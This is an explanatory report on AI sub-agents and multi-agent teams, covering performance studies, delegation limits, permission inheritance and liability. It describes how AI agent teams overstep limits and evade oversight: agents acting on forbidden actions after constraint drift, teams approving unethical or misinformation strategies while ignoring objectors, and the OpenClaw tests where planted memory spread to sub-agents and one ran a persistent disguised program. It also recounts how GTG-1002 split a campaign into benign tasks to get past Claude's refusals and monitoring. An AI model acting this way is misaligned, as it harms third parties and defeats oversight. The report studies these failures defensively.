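CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

If the orchestrator uses one step to start twelve sub-agents that take 10 steps each, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the agents took 121 in total. If one sub-agent takes 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Splitting the short jobs further wouldn't lower the count, but splitting the long one into four equal parts would bring it back to 11. Moonshot limited critical steps during training and chose tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the limit, such as reading large collections of documents. It never told the model to delegate, but as training went on, the model used more sub-agents in parallel and its accuracy rose. The limit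 restricts waiting time but not expense. If each sub-agent takes 10 steps, running a hundred costs about ten times as much as running ten, but the number of critical steps is the same.

The swarm beat a single Kimi K2.5 agent in all three of Moonshot's comparisons. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own test, the swarm scored 58.3 and the single agent 41.6, but Moonshot had designed those tasks to reward splitting up the work. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the swarm scored 78.4 and the single agent 60.6, but a single agent that discarded its history when its context window filled up scored 74.9. Much of the swarm's advantage on BrowseComp seems to come from keeping each agent's context short, which a single agent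 can partly do for itself.

### From Anthropic's system to current products

Anthropic's 2025 system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system's agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched them slowly, one at a time, and failed.

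The team also used more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, so some of the 90.2% gain may be due to the extra tokens rather than better organisation. Anthropic also warned that most coding offered fewer independent subtasks than research did.

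Coding products adopted sub-agents anyway. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) lists Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code among the products that offer sub-agents, including custom ones. It treats this as evidence that the product delegates work, but not that Anthropic trained the model to do so. Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose maker explicitly says it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and outsiders don't have enough detail to reproduce that training.

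Moonshot advertised a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, then raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. The newborn review would need only about a dozen sub-agents. With K2.6, Moonshot also previewed a feature that lets people and agents from different companies work in one group.

### When a team beats a single agent

A fair test has to give a single agent and a team the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and capped the total number of turns, so each team member got fewer turns than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for the kind of team in which a parent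 directs sub-agents.

| Task | One agent | Parent with sub-agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among sub-agents. For a question about a merger, one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, a third can assess the effect on operations, and the parent combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team of agents assigned one sub-agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory,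 although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third sub-agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

Other kinds of team did better on some tasks. Agents that debated as equals outperformed a single agent by 9.2% in web research and 5.6% in office tasks. The worst results came from agents that worked separately while a program joined their answers without comparing them. They did 35% worse than a single agent in web research and 70% worse at crafting. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change from a single agent was −0.3%.

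Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold, which is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which converts to roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155), so the true threshold could be well above or below that. The results also include exceptions. A single agent managed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, and a parent with sub-agents still did worse. It managed 62.9% of the office tasks, and debating agents still did better. Whether the parts of a task can proceed independently looks like a better guide than the single agent's score.

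The full statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing. It predicts the scores themselves much less reliably, explaining only about 37% of their variation.

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a parent agent that checks their work reduces this to 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

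The study's teams had at most four agents, so its results may not carry over to swarms of a hundred. Its models are also about a year old. If newer models can do more of these tasks alone, a team has less to add to them, though people will also try harder tasks.

Later tests looked at how to organise a team and how large to make it. With a budget of $50 per task, the orchestrator in *SwarmResearch* beat another multi-agent system, CORAL, on 10 of 15 open-ended optimisation problems and tied on 2. Since CORAL is also a team, this is stronger evidence for having a good orchestrator than for having a team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building an application. The tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of them, while total use kept growing. The team size that used the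 fewest tokens per agent needn't be the one that produced the best application.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has used a far larger group. On 8 September 2026, it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 agents, all running at once, proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Whether this can happen is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

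OpenAI's staff set agents to work on Navier–Stokes and several other famous problems on 1 September. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

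OpenAI says the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Divided among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, but the true averages are lower because other groups also worked on the problem. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

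It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. The agents also ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and the staff switched to an improved version partway through. OpenAI says people set up the groups and steered them, and doesn't mention any agent creating another. Its account is therefore better evidence that thousands of agents can work on one problem than that an agent can design a team of that size.

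After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This protects strongly against gaps in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the prize problem correctly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the question as settled on the day of the announcement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* pointed out that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. More than two months later, Lo and Zhao (2026) still called it a "proposed resolution" in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a draft dated 20 November. OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize.

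### Nested delegation

Agents could reach such numbers without anyone planning it if sub-agents can create their own sub-agents. Suppose the research agent creates two, each of those creates two more, and so on. Level k holds 2ᵏ agents, so the twelfth level holds 2¹² = 4,096, and the whole tree, including the research agent, holds 8,191. If each level takes a minute to start the next, the tree reaches this size in twelve minutes. If every agent creates three instead, the twelfth level holds 531,441.

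Each agent in this tree creates only two helpers, so no single agent's behaviour looks excessive. A limit on depth would slow the growth, but an instruction such as "never start more than two sub-agents" would not, because every agent already follows it. If the research agent may create up to twelve sub-agents and they may create none, there are never more than 13 agents. If those twelve may each create twelve more, there could be 157.

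A budget also works, as long as parents have to share it. If the research agent starts with 10 million tokens and every agent splits all its tokens equally between two new agents, each agent on the twelfth level gets about 2,400, barely enough to read a brief and reply. But if the software gives every new agent a fresh allowance of 100,000 tokens, the tree can use 819 million.

Long chains can also distort the original request, because every parent rewrites it for the next level. Suppose the university asked only for studies of babies born at full term, and each rewriting has a 5% chance of dropping that condition. After twelve levels, the chance that the condition remains is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

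## What a sub-agent receives: memory, authority and responsibility

A parent can also pass on too much. If the research agent starts its figure-checker with a copy of everything it holds, the checker gets the notes from every earlier review, the key to the journal database, and any malicious text the research agent has picked up from the web. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) sets out three rules for what a child agent should receive and reports that a popular agent program broke all three when tested.

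### Three rules for inheritance

Cai and colleagues model a group of agents as a tree. The main agent, a₀, is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. When an agent a creates a child b, it gives the child:

- a role, ρ(b), such as retrieval or verification, which determines the tools and services the child may use, τ(ρ(b))
- a set of capabilities, κ(b), such as creating agents, stopping them or talking to the user
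- a memory mode, which can be a full copy of the parent's memory, a part of it, or none
- a lifespan, which is either one job or indefinite

The figure-checker's only tool would be a PDF reader. It would have no authority over other agents, start with only the review and its forty papers in memory, and last for one job.

Under the first rule, a child gets no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows. Here m(a) is the parent's memory, m(b) is the memory the child receives, and σ(a, b) is the part the parent selects. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

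Full: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
Partial: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b)
None: m(b) = ∅

The second rule is that a child can use only the tools and services that its role needs:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

The third rule is about who may stop an agent. If E is the list of parent–child pairs, then:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀)

Under this formula, an agent can stop another only if it has the capability to stop others and is either the target's parent or the main agent. An agent in the middle of the tree therefore can't stop its own grandchild, although Cai and colleagues also write that a parent may stop any of its descendants. The difference matters when the agent in between has finished but its helpers are still running.

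The model covers only what comes from the parent, so its memory rule doesn't apply to any instructions the figure-checker takes from a colleague's library.

### Four defects in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues ran their tests on OpenClaw, which had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than any other open-source personal agent. They kept most of its default settings but turned on command-line access. They assumed an attacker had already planted text in one agent's memory, and asked how far the damage could spread.

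To test memory, the researchers gave the main agent a private rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a certain word came up. They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, without telling the sub-agent about the rule. The sub-agent followed the rule anyway. The researchers had changed the file in the meantime, and the sub-agent reported the new contents, so it was carrying out the rule and not repeating an old answer. If every agent copies its whole memory to the sub-agents it creates, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches every agent below it.

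The second defect was that OpenClaw, by default, gave sub-agents every tool except the ones for managing sessions, so even one created to tell jokes could run commands on the computer. In the test, a sub-agent ran a disguised program and set it to start again whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw didn't block any of this or require anyone to confirm it.

Inherited memory also goes out of date. A child works from the copy it got at the start, so if the university later withdraws an instruction, the parent gets the update and the child doesn't. Likewise, if someone deletes a planted instruction from the parent, the child still has its copy. Cai and colleagues demonstrated a slightly different problem with a shared file. The main agent read the file and recorded that it was safe, and that record stayed the same after a sub-agent changed the file. Ordinary programs that share files can fail in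 the same way.

In the last test, the main agent created two sub-agents to track the price of Bitcoin. The researchers told one sub-agent to stop the other, and it did, though it was neither the other's parent nor the main agent. This would have been more serious if the stopped sub-agent had been assigned to monitor the one that stopped it.

| Defect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Children receive the parent's whole memory | Label each part of the memory, and copy only the parts that the child's role is cleared for |
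| Children can use nearly every tool | Register each child's tools when it starts, and check every use against the list |
| Corrections don't reach children that are already running | Keep a shared log of changes and withdrawals, which a child checks before it acts on anything it inherited |
| One child can stop another | Let only the parent or the main agent stop a child, and send other requests to the parent for approval |

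Cai and colleagues explain how each remedy would have prevented the failure, but report no tests of them. The registry is the most convincing remedy because it works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. A child can't add to its list of tools after it starts, and a parent can't give it a tool that the parent lacks. Read literally, a fixed list would also leave a child unable to stop any helper it creates later. The memory labels look weaker because they depend on someone labelling every part correctly, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. Also, a malicious instruction inside a paper that the figure-checker has to read would pass the filter along with the paper.

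Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five more companies (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI). All five models reproduced the failures, and they conclude that the fault is in the software around the model. This conclusion is persuasive for memory and tools, which OpenClaw hands out regardless of what the model does. It is less persuasive for the last defect, because the model had to agree to stop its sibling, and a more cautious model might have refused. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or success rates, so it shows that these failures can happen with each model but not how often they do.

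Two other open-source programs, Agent Zero and Hermes, did better. Their sub-agents start with a short description of their role instead of the parent's full memory, and they cannot stop one another. Hermes also asks the user before it runs certain dangerous commands. But Cai and colleagues attribute most of these advantages to missing features, which the developers may add later. Neither program ties tools to roles, and in both, corrections still don't reach a sub-agent that is already running.

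### Conditions that don't survive the hand-off

Copying less memory to a child makes it easier to leave out something important. Suppose the university attaches five conditions to its review of newborn hearing tests: cover only babies born at full term, use only studies since 2015, buy no articles, email no authors, and store no patient data. If each hand-off again has a 5% chance of dropping each condition, independently of the others, the chance that all five remain after one hand-off is 0.95⁵, or 77%. After three hand-offs it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%.

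It matters a lot whether the conditions are dropped independently. If each summary instead copies the whole list 95% of the time and drops it 5% of the time, all five conditions reach the last agent after three hand-offs in 0.95³ = 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the last agent receives none of them.

Long chains of hand-offs also seem to be unusual so far. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), which drew on 8,058 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, describes real teams of agents as "almost flat". A single hand-off is therefore the most useful case to measure.

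*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents. In one set-up, a parent agent describes the work in a message to a coding sub-agent, which can see only that message and any files already in the workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the parent had a detail that the program needed but didn't pass it on. Most of these omissions were in compliance-review tasks, where builds with an omission scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The parent's instructions called for "relevant context" but didn't mention copying details exactly.

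The 5% assumption implies that 23% of hand-offs lose at least one of the five conditions, more than twice the measured rate of 9.9%. But the measured rate is a minimum, because a detail that the parent passed on too late was counted as the sub-agent's mistake. At that rate, three hand-offs in a row would lose nothing 73% of the time (0.901³).

A sub-agent can sometimes guess what its parent meant. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), which planted faults in a chain of calculations, agents recovered from an ambiguous instruction 30% of the time. Lessons an agent has worked out for itself are hard to pass on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss of such lessons at hand-off in all six models it tested.

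A condition can also stay in the text but lose its effect. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks with a condition that had to be met before the agent could act, such as a security team approving a document before anyone sent it outside the company. One call to a model identified the missing approval, a second wrote the hand-off, and a third, which couldn't see the original policy, chose what to do. In one case, the hand-off described the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent noted that the approval was missing but still asked to send the document.

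Sun and colleagues compared several ways of writing the hand-off, across six model configurations:

| Hand-off | Condition no longer binding | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States the condition directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Puts a plan ahead of the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Leaves the missing approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
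| Several rounds of shortening | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These numbers are too high to use as everyday rates. The experiment steered the hand-offs into forms likely to weaken the condition, and the last agent's instructions let it proceed if the hand-off mentioned the condition only as a caveat. A single response also simulated all the rounds of shortening, so 97.2% doesn't measure the loss at each step. The experiment does show convincingly that the wording matters, because the policy was the same in every case and hand-offs that stated the condition directly never led to a forbidden action.

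Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged hand-offs with a full statement of the condition: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do meanwhile. The agents that received these hand-offs chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time before the repair and never afterwards. Most of the improvement came from telling the agent to stop. In a related test, adding only an explicit stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only a description of what was missing left them at 73.4%.

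Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions to 1.6% without any repair. But this protects only the agent that gets the reminder. If that agent passes the damaged text to its own sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the problem.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this loss of force "constraint drift". They propose storing the most important rules outside the messages, as signed records that each have a version number, an expiry date, a scope and a test that a program can run. Before any risky action, a program would check the current records, regardless of what the agent remembers or what is in its brief. Suppose a coding agent may change only the files that handle logins. If a carelessly written brief includes the instruction to "clean up irrelevant files" and the agent tries to delete a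 test, the program would block the deletion.

This would work well for some of the university's conditions, since a program can easily block an email or a purchase. But it can't easily tell whether a study covers only babies born at full term. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every rule has an accurate test and the program correctly predicts what each action will do. For the full-term condition, the parent's best option is probably to copy the university's exact words into every brief.

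### Authority that can only narrow

A permission can be much sturdier than an instruction. Suppose the university's finance office runs an agent that may read mail, send mail and make payments, and the agent creates a child to search the mail for unpaid invoices. The child needs only to read. The general rule is:

authority(child) ⊆ authority(parent) ∩ needs(task)

The symbol ∩ means the elements that the two sets share, so here {read, send, pay} ∩ {read} = {read}. If the child creates a helper, the helper can't do more than read either. Even if a garbled brief tells the helper to pay an invoice, it can't, because the bank checks the key rather than the brief.

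*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes this narrowing one of its main recommendations. It would limit what a child can reach through each tool, as well as which tools it may use. The invoice-searcher, for instance, might get access only to messages from known suppliers, since the whole mailbox also contains salary letters and password-reset links. In high-risk fields such as health care, the framework would grant access only when a task needs it and withdraw it when the task ends. If an agent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions and any it had passed down the chain.

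They also suggest separate limits on which permissions an agent may hand out. An agent that is competent to pay invoices may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with the bank account. In that case, a third party could approve the transfer of permission.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes what such a permission might look like. A person called Alice signs a digital credential that names her agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Anyone who deals with the agent can check the signature, and the permission expires automatically when the period ends.

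Spending limits need more care than permissions to read or send because a parent agent has to divide them among its children, as it does with token budgets. If the finance agent may spend £500 and gives each of its ten children a £500 limit, no child has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend £5,000. The bank can also prevent this by enforcing one total for the parent and all its children.

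Narrowing each agent's authority also limits only what it can do alone. If one child may read mail and another may send it, the first can pass a confidential letter to the second, which can send it out. A child that only searches invoices can also do harm through its parent. If a fake invoice gives a criminal's account number, the child can't pay it, but it can report the number, without detecting the fraud, to the finance agent, which can. Security engineers call such a parent a "confused deputy", an agent tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The finance office would still need to check new account numbers before any payment goes out.

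An agent with narrower permissions has to stop and ask for approval more often. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-risk work run without interruption and save the requests for uncertain or dangerous steps. They warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

### Checking the work and taking the blame

For Tomašev and colleagues, delegation includes deciding who is responsible for the result and how someone will check it. They propose that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and otherwise split it into smaller parts until each one is checkable. For example, "Report the share of babies tested, with the page number of the source" is easier to verify than "Write about screening in Japan". But some work can't be split into checkable parts. Someone must still judge whether the evidence for screening is convincing, even after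 an agent has checked every figure behind it.

Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B gives part of the work to C. A may have no contact with C and no right to inspect its work. Under the framework, B checks C's work and passes the result to A with a signed record of the check. A then verifies B's own work and confirms that B checked C's. This saves A a lot of effort, but the signature proves only that B approved the work. If B overlooked a mistake, A will probably overlook it too, and two agents that run on the same model may well miss the same kinds of mistakes.

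Responsibility follows the same path. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims against B, and B can then claim against C. B can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. In a very long chain, the person who made the original request might still have no practical way to find out what happened. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add "liability firebreaks" to the framework, which are set points in the chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the person for fresh authority.

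An agent has no money of its own, however, so "accepting liability" must mean that a person or company behind the agent will pay. This makes sense if three companies run A, B and C. If the university runs all three, it would be claiming damages from itself. The framework also has agents put down a deposit that they lose if the work is bad, but their owner provides that money too.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that we can trust employees with authority partly because they have something to lose if they abuse it. When an AI system misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper concludes that trust has to begin with limits on what the system can do. The university should therefore rely more on the figure-checker's lack of a database key than on any penalty.

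All this checking takes time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would not be worth doing for short, simple and low-risk tasks, so a figure-checker might reasonably skip most of it. They also worry that only richer users would pay for thorough checks, and that competing agents would cut them to save money. They propose making some checks compulsory, such as those on payments and health data. This would need a regulator or a marketplace willing to enforce them.

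### Who answers for a sub-agent

If the figure-checker approves a wrong dose and a patient comes to harm, nobody can sue the figure-checker. In a simpler case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame an agent that its chatbot created.

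The firm that supplies an AI system may also be legally responsible for what the system does. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California ruled that a case could proceed on the claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent (in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf). The ruling did not decide the case.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can't easily escape liability for negligence by saying that no person wrote a sub-agent's instructions and so it couldn't have predicted what the sub-agent would do. Under existing law, the paper argues, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. It cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), among other cases, in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh.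 A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. Burns from a lamp were foreseeable, which was enough for liability even though the explosion was a surprise. Agents have exceeded their instructions in several published incidents, so on this argument a university that gives an agent wide powers should expect harm of that kind.

The law is less clear about how much care it requires. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after cyberattacks that allegedly involved its agents. The state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The law also hasn't settled whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove which agent in a chain made the mistake. But Blycha and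 colleagues warn that it could discourage people from using agents at all, unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

The other proposals differ in how much they would change. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe what organisations can do now and where their control runs out. The authors work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. It sorts groups of agents by how much common governance they have:

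- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. The research agent and its figure-checker are an example, since the university can inspect, change or stop either of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules. This would apply if the research agent hired a statistics agent through a marketplace that both owners had joined.
- In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. The research agent might find a translation agent on the internet and know nothing about its owner.

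This is a useful way to sort created agents, because responsibility gets harder to trace at each step. In the first case, the university is the obvious organisation to hold responsible, and the main difficulty is evidence. A sub-agent's working notes usually disappear when it stops, so the university has to save a record of who created each agent, with what instructions and permissions. In the second case, the marketplace can require everyone to keep such records. In the third, the translation agent's owner may have kept none, and the university has no power to demand them. Reid and colleagues identify gaps of this kind for policymakers but leave others to decide how to close them.

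Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a register would tie each AI agent to at least one identified person or company. The agent would carry legal terms in machine-readable form, and software would check its actions against them as they happened. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". Blycha and colleagues argue that an organisation's own technical controls aren't enough, because they can determine which files an agent is able to open but not whether the person who gave it access had the right to do so.

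Their definition of an AI agent includes agents that other agents create, even copies, so on a plain reading a sub-agent that checks figures would also need an entry in the register. Creating an agent would then have legal consequences. A system like this could also limit how many sub-agents an agent may create, for what purposes, and how many levels deep. The register would then show who had approved each limit.

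The practical objection to registering every agent is that nested delegation can create thousands of them within minutes, and many might finish before anyone could look at their entries. The university could register only the research agent and let its entry cover its helpers, but then the register wouldn't show which helper caused the harm. A register of every agent would also reveal a great deal about what organisations are doing, so whoever runs it would need to keep it secure.

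A named owner doesn't guarantee real control, either. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of delegation merely to absorb the blame, and a junior employee whose name is on ten thousand entries would be in that position. Criminals would not register. Blycha and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that organisations admit only registered agents to their systems, which would work only if most organisations joined. They list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and say that its basis in legislation and its testing in practice are among the open questions.

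For a figure-checker that runs only inside the university, AULA would add little to ordinary negligence law and a well-kept log. It would help most with the translation agent from the internet, since the university would at least know whom to sue. But registration is also hardest to enforce for that agent, because its owner may be in a country that has no register.

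## How teams of created agents fail

Registers, logs and narrow permissions deal with agents one at a time. A team can still cause harm even when each member has suitable permissions and does nothing objectionable by itself. For example, a criminal could ask one agent to list the university's suppliers, another to write a polite reminder about an overdue bill, and a third to lay out the letter in a particular supplier's style. A helpful secretary would do any one of these jobs, but together they produce a fraudulent invoice.

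### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation explains that the group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked benign, then had Claude sub-agents carry them out. This got past both Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

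People built this team and chose its purpose. Claude did part of a parent agent's work by splitting the task, but Anderson doesn't say whether Claude or the group's software started the sub-agents. The instance that split the task had the best chance of recognising what the task was for. The sub-agents had much less information, so training each of them to refuse harmful requests would have helped only a little.

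Catching this kind of attack requires looking at the pieces together. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that read each agent's record separately failed to catch it. A company can link requests from one customer, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts or give some to a model running on the attacker's own computers.

### Three checkers with one blind spot

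Adding checkers helps less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose the university runs three figure-checkers and each misses 10% of the wrong figures. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the wrong figures (0.1³) get past all three. If all three miss the same ones, 10% still get through, and the second and third checkers add expense without catching any more errors.

Copies of one model probably fall between these extremes, since even identical agents don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each checker's misses come from a shared weakness, such as misreading tables printed sideways. Then 5% of all errors are invisible to every copy, and each copy independently misses 5/95 of the rest. The share of errors that gets past n copies is:

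0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)ⁿ

One copy lets through 10%, two let through about 5.3%, and three about 5.0%. Even a hundred copies would do no better than 5%, whereas a single checker on another model might read sideways tables well. For this reason, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family. He bases this on recent incidents rather than measured error rates, so how much copies' mistakes overlap is still an open question.

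### Problems that no agent owns

A checker also has to see catching a problem as its own job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, describes teams in which agents let obvious problems pass. The researchers gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

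In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each task on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company, so one tempting way to make money was a practice that a regulator had alleged to be illegal. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and worked by email.

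The other two tasks were programming jobs in which a project manager divided up the work and the coding agents approved each other's parts. The first program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, and the researchers had made fake news more popular on average. The second had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. The researchers set up every team and its roles, so the study tests how agents share out work in a ready-made team, not how well an agent designs one.

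An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals with more business value than single agents did, but their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Refusals explain only part of the gap, which was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed them. Acting out a consultancy doesn't explain the gap alone either, because each single agent was told to imagine the same discussion before writing its proposal.

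Human raters also scored teams lower than single agents when they judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams averaged 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it may have exaggerated the gap.

The teams' messages suggest why this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering the ethics. When an agent objected, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal came from the agents that were still willing. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself but approved the strategy.

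Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumed someone else was responsible for ethics, and that having a reviewer may have made the others less careful. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap. Poor teamwork might explain some of the careless approvals equally well. The computer scientist Diyi Yang reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. A reviewer that can't keep track of another agent's work will miss ethical problems as well as ordinary bugs.

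The gap also depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

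With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment, along with most of the teams' business advantage. In the news task, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in teams, but the gap between the two stayed the same. Better training of the single model therefore fixed the team's behaviour in some tasks but not others.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap between teams and single agents, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues originally called their paper *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, then changed "Are" to "can be", which fits these results better. They tested five models, all from 2025, on tasks chosen to set profit against ethics, so the study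 can't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

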